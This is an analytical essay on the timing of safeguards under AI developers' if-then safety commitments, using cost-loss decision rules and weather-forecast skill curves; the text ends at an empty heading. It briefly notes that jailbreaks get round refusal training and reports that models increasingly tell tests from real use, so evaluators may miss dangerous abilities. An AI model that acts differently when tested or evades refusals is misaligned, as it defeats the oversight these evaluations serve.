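# When to trigger AI safety measures as capability forecasts sharpen over time

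## Conditional safety commitments and the timing problem

Companies that develop advanced AI have promised to strengthen safeguards if their models become able to do certain dangerous things, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Under this kind of promise, called a conditional commitment or if-then commitment, safeguards Y must be in place if a model has capability X. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the harm a capable model could do, such as monitoring user requests, limiting access, securing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run), or halting training.

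Many safeguards take a long time to build, and someone has to decide when to start without knowing exactly when a model will cross a given threshold. Forecasts of the crossing usually improve as it gets closer, but by then it may be too late to build the safeguards in time.

### The original proposal

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of conditional safety commitments in 2023, gave its standard statement in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place and will, if necessary, delay deployment or development until it does.

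Karnofsky uses the example of a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Its developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

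Neither safeguard is easy. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that get round its training to refuse, and anyone who holds the weights can undo that training altogether. Karnofsky called reliable refusal an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution on any particular schedule. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, found that jailbreaking had become harder but still sometimes worked.

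Much of the appeal of conditional commitments is that people can sign them without agreeing on dates. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year can make the same promise as someone who expects it never, because the doubter expects to have to do little beyond testing. But companies still need a forecast to plan their hiring. In the same primer, Karnofsky recommends that companies use their commitments to draw up roadmaps, and in his example the company expects models with this capability in N years, so it must staff the work to be ready by then.

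Where should the thresholds lie? Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six "tripwires", his word for capability thresholds:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state programme of moderate means to deploy far more damaging weapons of that sort;
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective;
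- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a state programme of moderate means;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities;
- automating AI research itself, or dramatically accelerating it.

Each capability had to come with a plausible account of how it would lead to very large harm, meaning a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. It also had to be one that might emerge fairly soon, and its description had to be precise enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision.

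Karnofsky's remaining criterion, that reducing the risk to a low level must require challenging safeguards, bears most directly on timing. If a quick, cheap measure would be enough, Karnofsky sees no clear need for a conditional commitment, because the developer can take the measure once the risk looks even somewhat plausible. Conditional commitments are meant for safeguards that are expensive or need long preparation "and even innovation", which are the cases where a late start does the most damage.

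### The company frameworks

AI companies have written such commitments into published policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which follows a rewrite in February 2026, sets out capability thresholds, the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt at each, and more demanding safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. A model at the High level must have safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", defined as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took countermeasures.

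In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of them had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. These commitments remain mostly voluntary, although California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

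### Measurement, forecast and trigger

These policies involve measurements, forecasts and triggers, which are easy to confuse. A measurement is a finding, based on testing an existing model on a set of tasks, that the model has, lacks or might have a dangerous ability. A forecast is a claim about a model that does not exist yet, for instance that some developer will probably have one that can do X by the end of next year. The trigger is the observation or forecast that starts the safeguard work. A developer can use either a measurement or a forecast as its trigger, and can set the trigger well below the capability threshold. The word "tripwire" can be confusing because it suggests a trigger, whereas Karnofsky uses it for the capability level by which the safeguard work should be finished.

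OpenAI has used several kinds of trigger. In June 2025 it announced stronger safeguards while its models were still approaching the High threshold for biology. That December, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg Government that the company was assuming new models could pose a high risk, so it could act without waiting for a test to show that any did. In August 2026 the trigger was a test result. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

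"Could not rule out" is a typical result, and it shows that these measurements are less certain than the word "measurement" suggests. Nobody can settle Karnofsky's weapons example by having amateurs try to make and release a real weapon with a model's help, so testers mostly use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology. A poor score on an easy test is reassuring, but a good score leaves the question largely open. The model might also do better with different prompts or tools, or it might have done well only because it had memorised similar tasks. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) was reporting that it had become increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and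 that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like.

### When build time exceeds the time left

Suppose, though, that the tests were perfect. A developer that waited for them could still be too late.

A safeguard's build time is the time from the decision to put it in place until it works. A forecast's lead time is the time from when it is issued until the event it predicts. If a model will cross the capability threshold at time T and the safeguard's build time is B, the developer has to start work by T − B for the safeguard to be ready in time. A forecast of the crossing can prompt that start only if its lead time is at least B.

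If the developer uses the measurement as its trigger, work starts at T at the earliest, because testers cannot find an ability that does not exist yet. If testing and deliberation take a further time d, work starts at T + d and the safeguard arrives B + d late. With a hypothetical build time of twelve months and two months for testing, the safeguard is fourteen months late. Better tests can shorten that delay by at most two months, so even a flawless test that gave its result on the day of the crossing would leave the safeguard twelve months late.

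If the developer ignores the delay clause and goes ahead during that year, the public is exposed to an unprotected model. If it honors the clause, it holds the model back until the safeguards are ready. A halt can serve as the fallback for every other safeguard because it takes almost no time to put in place. But it shifts the burden of starting late from the people at risk to the developer and to those who would have benefited from the model.

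OpenAI had a mild version of this problem with Astra. When the test results came in, some of its internal work on the model did not meet the security controls it now thought necessary, so it paused that work. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. At least some of the security work would have been less disruptive in the months before the tests. The example is imperfect because OpenAI was also responding to a security breach involving a different model, and because it did follow the order set out in its framework, though it lost research time by doing so.

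Karnofsky saw the difficulty and suggested a buffer, so that a developer can act when tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting until a model has clearly reached it. This helps, but the developer still has to estimate how fast models are improving to know whether the buffer leaves enough time to build the safety measures. Anthropic had this problem with the first version of its policy, which mentioned a buffer of a sixfold increase in scale. Reviewing the policy's first year in October 2024, Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

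### Acting on thin evidence

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" to explain why policymakers hesitate to build every safety measure at once. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk adopting measures that are ineffective or even harmful, and may then entrench them. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society vulnerable.

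A developer who starts on a safeguard early also risks doing needless work. The capability may come years later than people feared, or in a form the safeguard does not fit, since anyone who builds early has to guess what the danger will look like.

Even in hindsight, it is not always clear whether a developer acted too early or too late. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to assess how far material obstacles, rather than a lack of knowledge, hold back people who want such weapons, so it is hard to say whether the safeguards prevented anything.

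### Tripwires in place of forecasts

Some researchers want to plan for AI risks without relying on forecasts. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object to "predict-then-act" planning, in which a government ranks risks by likelihood and impact and prepares for those at the top. They argue that this method fails for AI because expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude and capabilities can emerge abruptly. Their example is the British risk register, which ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, so they were a poor fit for COVID-19. They say if-then commitments "partially escape" the reliance on prediction, because a commitment fixes who acts and how "without needing to predict when", and the tests work as tripwires rather than forecasts.

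They propose that governments use capability-based planning, a method long used in defence and homeland security. "Capability" here means something a government can do, such as containing a model that has copied itself to rented computers, not something a model can do. Planners first assemble a library of crisis scenarios, which they choose for variety rather than likelihood. They then rate each government capability against each scenario by whether it applies, whether the government could deploy it in time, whether it is necessary, how well it would work, and what side effects it would have. Finally, they set priorities by an explicit rule, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or protecting only against the worst cases.

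Mengesha and colleagues tried this on 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and they treat the results as illustrative. In the vast majority of cases, the raters judged that a government could not use the capability within the scenario's timescale unless it had actively prepared beforehand. The results were somewhat better for biological and cyber crises, because existing institutions could do part of the work.

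That finding is hard to reconcile with the hope of doing without forecasts. A tripwire can replace a forecast only if the response takes less time than the harm does, so most of the capacity to respond must be built before the tripwire is triggered. The paper accepts this, arguing that a state has to work out which bodies would respond, and with what powers and resources, long before any model reaches the threshold. It recommends preparing now and keeping that capacity ready, regardless of the forecasts.

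This seems right for preparations that are cheap and useful in almost any future, such as settling which agency is in charge and what legal powers it has, and no forecast of AI progress would add much. It is less convincing for a safeguard that is expensive to build and run and addresses only one danger, which is probably true of security good enough to keep a well-resourced state away from a model's weights. The paper predicts that a broad set of scenarios will produce a list of capabilities well beyond any realistic budget. Someone will then have to postpone part of the list, based on a view, stated or not, about how long those items can wait.

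A developer in this position may know roughly how long a safeguard takes to build. It also has a forecast of when a model will need that safeguard, which is vague today but will probably be sharper next year. How likely and how soon must that need appear before the developer should start building?

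## The cost-loss rule for acting on a single forecast

Meteorologists have a standard rule for how likely a bad event must be to justify protecting against it, for someone with one forecast and one chance to act. Protection is justified if the probability of the event is greater than the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection would prevent. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, and most of the difficulty in applying the rule to AI is in estimating the probability, cost and loss.

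### Deriving the rule

Suppose a bad event may happen, and someone can choose whether to protect against it. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and we assume for now that it works perfectly. If the event happens without protection, it causes a loss L.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of the event. Protecting costs C whether or not the event happens. Not protecting leads to a loss of L if the event happens and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of pL. Protecting therefore costs less on average when C < pL. Dividing both sides by L, the rule is to protect when p > C/L.

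With C = 10 and L = 100, in any units, the threshold C/L is 10%. At a probability of 15%, the expected loss without protection is 15, which is more than C, so protecting is better. At 5%, the expected loss is only 5, so going unprotected is better. If C is greater than L, the threshold exceeds 100% and no forecast can justify protecting.

Someone who follows the rule will often take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. At 15%, the event fails to happen 85 times in 100. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, applies the same table to the villagers in the fable. Their C was mostly the opportunity cost of the work they missed while running about the hills, and L was the flock. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. If a flock is worth many wasted trips, a few false alarms are no reason to stay at home,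 as long as the boy's cries still carry some information.

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, credit the version of the cost-loss rule that climate scientists use to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published it in 1969. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces the cost-loss problem further back, to a 1950 paper by Thompson, and a similar structure for yes/no forecasts to Ångström and Bilham in 1922. Wilks, who was Murphy's student, also credits him with the first measure, in 1977, of what forecasts are worth to people with different cost-loss ratios.

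Cost-loss ratios are often low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower should therefore act on a 4% chance of rain.

### Safeguards that only partly work

AI safeguards rarely give complete protection. If a safeguard prevents a share e of the loss, someone who uses it still expects to lose (1 − e)pL on top of the cost C. The safeguard is then worth using when p > C/(eL). In the example, a safeguard that prevents 80% of the loss raises the threshold from 10% to 10/80, or 12.5%. If it prevented only 5% of the loss, the threshold would be 200%, and no forecast could justify using it.

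Richardson reaches the same result from a more general table with a different expense in each cell. The denominator of the cost-loss ratio is always the part of the loss that protection can prevent.

### What a forecast is worth

Someone can use the rule to decide when to act on a probability. The value of a forecaster's warnings depends on the forecaster's record. The hit rate H is the share of events for which the forecaster gave a warning, the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-events for which they gave one, and the base rate s is how often the event happens overall.

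In an example with 100 decisions, C = 10 and L = 100, the event happens 20 times, so s = 0.2. The forecaster warns of 16 of the 20 events (H = 0.8) and gives false warnings on 16 of the other 80 occasions (F = 0.2). A user who protects at every warning does so 32 times, at a cost of 320, and loses 400 from the four missed events, for a total of 720.

Without forecasts, the user could only choose one policy and stick to it. Always protecting would cost 1,000 and never protecting 2,000, so the better policy costs 1,000. With perfect forecasts, the user would protect on exactly the 20 occasions that needed it and pay 200. The real forecasts therefore save 280 out of a possible 800, or 35%. Richardson uses this share as the relative economic value of the forecasts, V. Writing a for C/L:

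V = [min(a, s) − F(1 − s)a + Hs(1 − a) − s] / [min(a, s) − sa]

Every term is an average expense per decision, measured in units of L. Always protecting costs a and never protecting costs s, so min(a, s) is the expense of the better fixed policy. The user spends F(1 − s)a on false alarms. Without warnings, the events would cost s. Each event that the forecaster catches replaces a loss of 1 with a cost of a, which saves Hs(1 − a) on average. In the denominator, sa is the expense with perfect forecasts.

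V = 1 means the forecasts are as good as perfect ones for this user. V = 0 means acting on them is no better than the best fixed policy. A negative V means the user should ignore them.

If a = s, the numerator reduces to s(1 − s)(H − F) and the denominator to s(1 − s), so V = H − F. In the example that is 0.6, the highest value any user can get. Always protecting and never protecting then have the same expected cost, so the base rate doesn't favor either policy and a forecast can add the most. Always protecting is already a good policy for users with a lower cost-loss ratio, and forecasts add less for them mainly because of missed events. For users with a higher ratio, never protecting is the better default, and false alarms reduce the savings from using a forecast.

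These forecasts are useful only to people with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.5. The low end of that range matters most for catastrophic risks. If L in the example rises from 100 to 500 and nothing else changes, the four misses cost 2,000. The user who trusts the forecasts then pays 2,320 in all, while always protecting still costs 1,000.

Richardson found a similar pattern in real yes/no rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Users with cost-loss ratios near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value. Probability forecasts from the same centre helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at a different threshold.

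Wilks argues that a forecaster who turns a probability into a yes or a no must pick a cutoff, and so makes the decision for the user without knowing the user's costs. AI companies do something like this when they announce that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's finding that it "could not rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level implies a low cutoff, which makes sense when the potential loss is large, but outsiders cannot tell how low. If the company published a probability, governments and insurers could compare it with their own cost-loss ratios.

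Nobody can calculate V for forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities, because measuring H, F and s requires a long run of similar cases, and H and F also change with lead time. The formula is still useful because it shows that an early-warning system can have a respectable record and yet be worthless to someone who cannot tolerate a miss.

### Measuring the cost

Part of C is spending on engineers, security and computing power for monitoring. Delay adds to C through lost revenue and research time, as OpenAI found when it paused some of its work on Astra. Strict filters also drive away legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions resemble an attacker's.

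What everyone else loses when a company holds a model back is the hardest part to measure. Maritime regulators faced a similar problem, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). They calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, since revenue may not capture benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

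A delay only postpones most of these benefits, so C is the value of having them sooner plus anything permanently lost in the meantime, which for a medical advance could include lives.

### Measuring the loss

Karnofsky's tripwires concern harms above $10 billion or $100 billion, which suggests an order of magnitude for L. Including deaths can make L much larger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at about $10 million, as US policymakers do. At that value, an attack that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of $1 trillion, and a fully effective safeguard costing $1 billion would be worthwhile if the probability of the attack were above 0.1%.

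The probability and the loss must refer to the same event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a model will cross a biological threshold next year, and that a crossing without safeguards has a 5% chance of leading to an attack with L = 1,000. The probability of an attack is then 2%. With C = 10 the threshold is 1%, so the developer should act. The rule gives the same answer when applied to the crossing itself. The average loss from an unprotected crossing is 50, so the threshold is 20%, which the 40% forecast exceeds. But comparing the 40% forecast with the 1% threshold would mix the two events and make the case for acting look far stronger than it is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely it was to do so. They warn that this can make the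 thresholds too restrictive.

Someone also has to decide which harms to count and over what period. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month window would fit the business cycle but could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. L also depends on the baseline, because it is the loss that protection would *prevent*, and a safeguard prevents little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which risk across the industry rises unnoticed because each comparison starts from a more dangerous baseline. If every company includes the models it expects its competitors to release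 in its baseline, each can conclude that its own safeguards hardly matter.

### When the loss is catastrophic

As L grows, the threshold C/L approaches zero. If L includes human extinction, and perhaps the loss of everyone who would otherwise have lived in the future, the threshold could be one in a billion or less. Nobody can show that the probability of a catastrophe is lower than that. The rule therefore seems to imply that a developer should immediately take every proposed precaution, whatever the forecast.

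In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley find the same problem in a prominent argument for preventing catastrophes for the sake of future generations. The argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, so democratic governments can't use it as a guide. Shulman and Thornley would rely on standard cost-benefit analysis, which they argue already justifies governments spending much more on catastrophic risks than they do.

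That approach gives thresholds that are low but not negligible. Jones calculates that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US GDP per head. A measure costing 1% of GDP for one year would therefore be worth its cost if it removed a risk of death of about one in 10,000. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no value. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

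Advanced AI might bring enormous wealth, so the cost of forgoing it, C, might be large enough to balance a very large L. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. A planner with realistic risk aversion pays a great deal to reduce the risk, and may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk cannot fall to zero. This conclusion reverses only if there is no upper limit to how much better life can get as consumption grows. The argument that a large C balances a large L is therefore fairly weak when the loss is extinction. It is stronger for a cyberattack costing $10 billion, where a few months without a useful model could plausibly cost as much as the attack.

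A better reply is that safeguards may prevent only part of the loss. With C = 10 and L = 10,000, the threshold for a perfect safeguard is 0.1%, but it rises to 10% if the safeguard prevents only 1% of the loss. An enormous L does not justify a measure that would barely reduce it. Anyone who appeals to extinction to support a particular safeguard should be able to estimate how much of the risk it would remove.

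It also helps to split L into separate losses. Suppose a model creates a 5% chance of a loss of 100 and a 0.1% chance of a loss of 20,000. The expected losses are 5 and 20. A filter that prevents 80% of the smaller harm and 10% of the larger saves 4 + 2 = 6, which is less than its cost of 8. Security that also costs 8, but prevents 20% of the smaller harm and 60% of the larger, saves 1 + 12 = 13 and is worth buying. The risk of the larger loss therefore justifies the security but not the filter. A developer with a limited number of engineers may have to be more selective, because work on one safeguard displaces work on another, and the lost protection is part of C.

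The objection holds for safeguards that are cheap and work well against a very large loss. Their thresholds are tiny, so the developer should build them without waiting for better forecasts. Karnofsky similarly saw no clear need for conditional commitments where a quick, cheap measure would do. Forecasts matter for measures that are expensive or only partly effective, such as halting training or moving all research into highly secure facilities, because their thresholds may be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

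### Probabilities without a track record

The rule assumes calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters had to build a record before users could assume this. The US Weather Bureau began officially issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. The next year Edward Epstein, Murphy's doctoral supervisor, described how much he would trust them before seeing any results. Wilks reads him as taking a 50% forecast to be compatible with a true probability anywhere from 20% to 80%. By 1980, half a year of forecasts across the country supplied samples of about 12,000, and users could rely on the stated probabilities without adjusting them.

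AI risk estimates have no comparable record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the state of the art. The methods that engineers use for nuclear plants depend on being able to list most of the ways a system could fail, and Jackson and colleagues think this is a poor fit for general-purpose AI in open-ended use.

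The rule still applies when a risk-neutral developer is unsure of the probability, because the developer can use the average. If it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, it should act as if the chance were 20%. But people disagree about the average, and nobody can check the person who supplies it. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company can exploit this to produce conveniently low estimates, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

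A rough probability estimate is sometimes enough to decide whether to act. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers likelihood bands that each span a factor of ten, such as from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. If assessors agree on that band, a developer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1% should act and one with a ratio of 50% should not. The band doesn't settle the decision for a developer with a ratio of 5%, because 5% falls inside it.

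The nuclear industry uses probabilities alongside a test that does not require them. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), operators must show that a plant's safety systems stay within conservative limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature, under worst-case assumptions. OpenAI did something similar in December 2025, when it planned as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity.

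Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under such high uncertainty. They mention alternatives such as Robust Decision Making, which tests each option against many possible futures, but these are also largely untested for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues think systematically weighing costs and benefits may be necessary anyway, because AI's potential benefits may have no parallel in other industries. Even so, they would let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them.

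The cost-loss rule can help work out what a decision implies about the probability of a loss. Suppose a developer declines to spend $50 million on a safeguard that would prevent half of a $100 billion loss. Under the rule, this makes sense only if the probability of the loss is below 0.1%. Asking the developer's managers whether they believe that may be easier than estimating the probability.

### Risk aversion, and who pays

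The rule so far assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average expense. Many people would pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss, and Richardson shows that this preference lowers the threshold for acting. With C = 20 and L = 100, a risk-neutral person protects when the chance of the loss is above 20%. Someone who is indifferent between paying 20 for certain and facing a 10% chance of losing 100 should protect above 10%. People can find their own threshold by considering hypothetical choices like this one, without putting a price on every outcome.

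Some safety regulation also favors precaution. British law requires operators in several industries to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a regulator took that to mean three times the benefit, the 10% threshold in the original example would fall to about 3%.

A more serious problem for AI is that the developer chooses the safeguards while other people bear most of the loss. Suppose again that C = 10 and L = 100, and that the developer pays the whole cost of protecting but would bear only 5 of the loss, through liability and damage to its reputation. The threshold for society is 10%, but the developer's ratio is 10/5, so protecting would lose it money even if the harm were certain. In practice, customers who lose access to a useful model also bear some of the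 cost. A developer may undervalue benefits it cannot charge for, which can push it towards more protection. Better forecasts would not fix either distortion. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set limits on acceptable risk.

### Published limits on acceptable risk

Regulators in other industries set such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Few seem to have derived their limits by weighing costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most had apparently reviewed and copied the limits of other industries or countries. For accidents that kill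 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

Nothing comparable is in effect for AI. Companies use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, usually without saying what probability of harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 4% on setting a risk tolerance because its framework referred to "acceptable" risk without defining it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and calls for public deliberation to choose one.

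*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) includes a sample risk limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In a second, explicitly fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a cybersecurity test must have a specified level of security to keep the chance of damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds because they are easier to test.

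These limits on acceptable risk mark the point above which a company must act whatever the cost, so they are not cost-loss ratios. A 1% annual chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 million a year. If 1% were the cost-loss ratio, complete protection would be worth at most $5 million a year, which is very little for a company training frontier models. When the risk is below the limit, a company can use the cost-loss rule to decide whether a safeguard is still worth building.

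## How forecast skill changes with lead time, in weather and in AI

The cost-loss rule uses a single forecast and assumes it is accurate. But a developer whose safeguard takes a year to build has to act on forecasts made a year ahead, which are usually less accurate than forecasts made a month ahead. Weather forecasters have measured how much accuracy falls as lead time grows, but AI forecasters have barely begun to do so.

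A skill curve plots a forecast's skill against its lead time. Skill is how much better the forecast does than a simple reference, such as always quoting the base rate:

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast) / (average error of the reference)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than the reference has a skill of 0. If the reference misses by 500 km on average and the forecast by 200 km, the skill is 0.6.

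### Building a skill curve

Drawing the curve requires many pairs of forecasts and outcomes at each lead time. Hurricane forecasters collect these quickly, because the US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours, and each forecast gives the storm's position at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, analysts review all the data and estimate where each storm really was, which the center calls the "best track". A forecast's error is the distance between the forecast position and the best track at that hour. Averaging the errors at each lead time gives an error curve. The error curve of a simple statistical model on the same storms serves as the reference, and comparing the two curves gives the skill.

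The National Hurricane Center had 347 official Atlantic forecasts to check in 2024 alone (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). Successive forecasts of the same storm share much of their error, so these amount to fewer than 347 independent cases, but the center's database of forecast errors goes back to 1970.

The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* gives average position errors for storms in the north-west Pacific:

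| Lead time (days) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in 2020–24 (km) | 34 | 67 | 121 | 191 | 297 | 421 | 554 | 661 |
| Error in 2025 (km) | 39 | 68 | 106 | 156 | 270 | 477 | 677 | 871 |

The average error grows about tenfold between one day and seven. In 2025 the three-day forecasts were better than the five-year average, but the seven-day forecasts were about a third worse. Long-range skill is also harder to measure, because many storms do not last a week. In the north-east Pacific that year, the Met Office had 172 possible cases at zero lead time and 13 at seven days.

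Forecasters can also use the curve to find how far ahead they can forecast before skill falls to a chosen level. In 2024 the European weather centre, ECMWF, found that its probability forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above Europe kept a skill of at least 25% for more than ten days, averaged over a year.

A forecast skill curve applies only to the quantity being forecast. CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, reports that in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, forecasts of where storms would go were more accurate than the recent average at every lead time, but forecasts of their strength suffered because some storms intensified very rapidly. Someone forecasting AI capabilities could similarly have a good record on average benchmark scores and still miss a jump in one dangerous ability.

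### When a forecast becomes worth using

The value of a forecast to a given user also changes with lead time. In this invented example, a forecaster gives yes/no warnings of an event with a base rate of 0.2. The last two columns show the warnings' relative economic value, V, to two users with different cost-loss ratios.

| Lead time | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | V if C/L = 0.1 | V if C/L = 0.4 |
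|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 6 months | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1 month | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The event happens on 20 of 100 occasions. With a year's notice, the forecaster warns of 12 of the 20 and gives 24 false warnings. Let each missed event cost L = 100. If protecting costs C = 10, a user who follows the warnings pays 360 to protect 36 times and loses 800 from the eight missed events, or 1,160 in total. As in the earlier example, always protecting would cost 1,000 and perfect forecasts 200, so V = (1,000 − 1,160)/800 = −0.20. If C = 40, following the warnings costs 1,440 + 800 = 2,240, compared with 2,000 for never protecting and 800 with perfect forecasts, so V is again −0.20.

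Both users should ignore the 12-month forecast because it doesn't change the best decision for either of them. The event happens in 12 of the 36 cases with a warning (33%) and 8 of the 64 without one (12.5%). Both rates are above 10% and below 40%, so a user with a cost-loss ratio of 10% should protect in both cases, and a user with a ratio of 40% should protect in neither. A user with a ratio of 20% should protect only after a warning, and would get 30% of the value of perfect forecasts by doing so.

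At six months, the probability of the event is 48% after a warning and 7% without one. At one month, the figures are 83% and 1%. The warnings now change what both of the original users should do, and V is positive for both.

A developer can therefore make some decisions without a good forecast. If a safeguard is cheap enough to be worth building even without a warning, the developer should build it now, because waiting for the forecast gains nothing. The developer should not build a safeguard in response to a warning if it is so expensive that the probability of harm stays below the safeguard's cost-loss ratio even after the warning.

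Whether a protective measure is worth taking also depends on the base rate. If the base rate were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same H and F at 12 months would give a probability of about 4% after a warning and 1% without one. A user with a ratio of 10% should not protect in either case. The base rate in the invented table is an assumption, and an AI developer has to argue for the one they use.

A forecasting tool from NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, calculates a "break-even lead time", the longest lead time at which a forecast still has positive value. If H and F in the table change steadily between six and twelve months, the break-even lead time is a little over nine months for both users. Someone whose safeguard takes ten months to build would have to decide using the base rate alone, however good the one-month forecast is.

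Poor long-range forecasts matter less to people who can adjust as they go. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, model a decision-maker who gets new forecasts of every future period in each period, with an accuracy that depends only on lead time. They find that short-range accuracy can be much more important than long-range accuracy, even when adjustment is expensive, because each distant period eventually gets close enough to forecast at short range. This holds although the cost of adjusting rises with the square of the change, so that a sudden large change costs more than several small ones, which should favour long-range planning.

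They accept that one-off decisions with a fixed delay before the result, such as planting a crop, do benefit from forecasts that are accurate that far ahead. Many AI safeguards seem more like planting. A half-finished secure data centre, for example, protects very little, whereas a developer can add people to a monitoring team a few at a time.

### The scored record of AI forecasts

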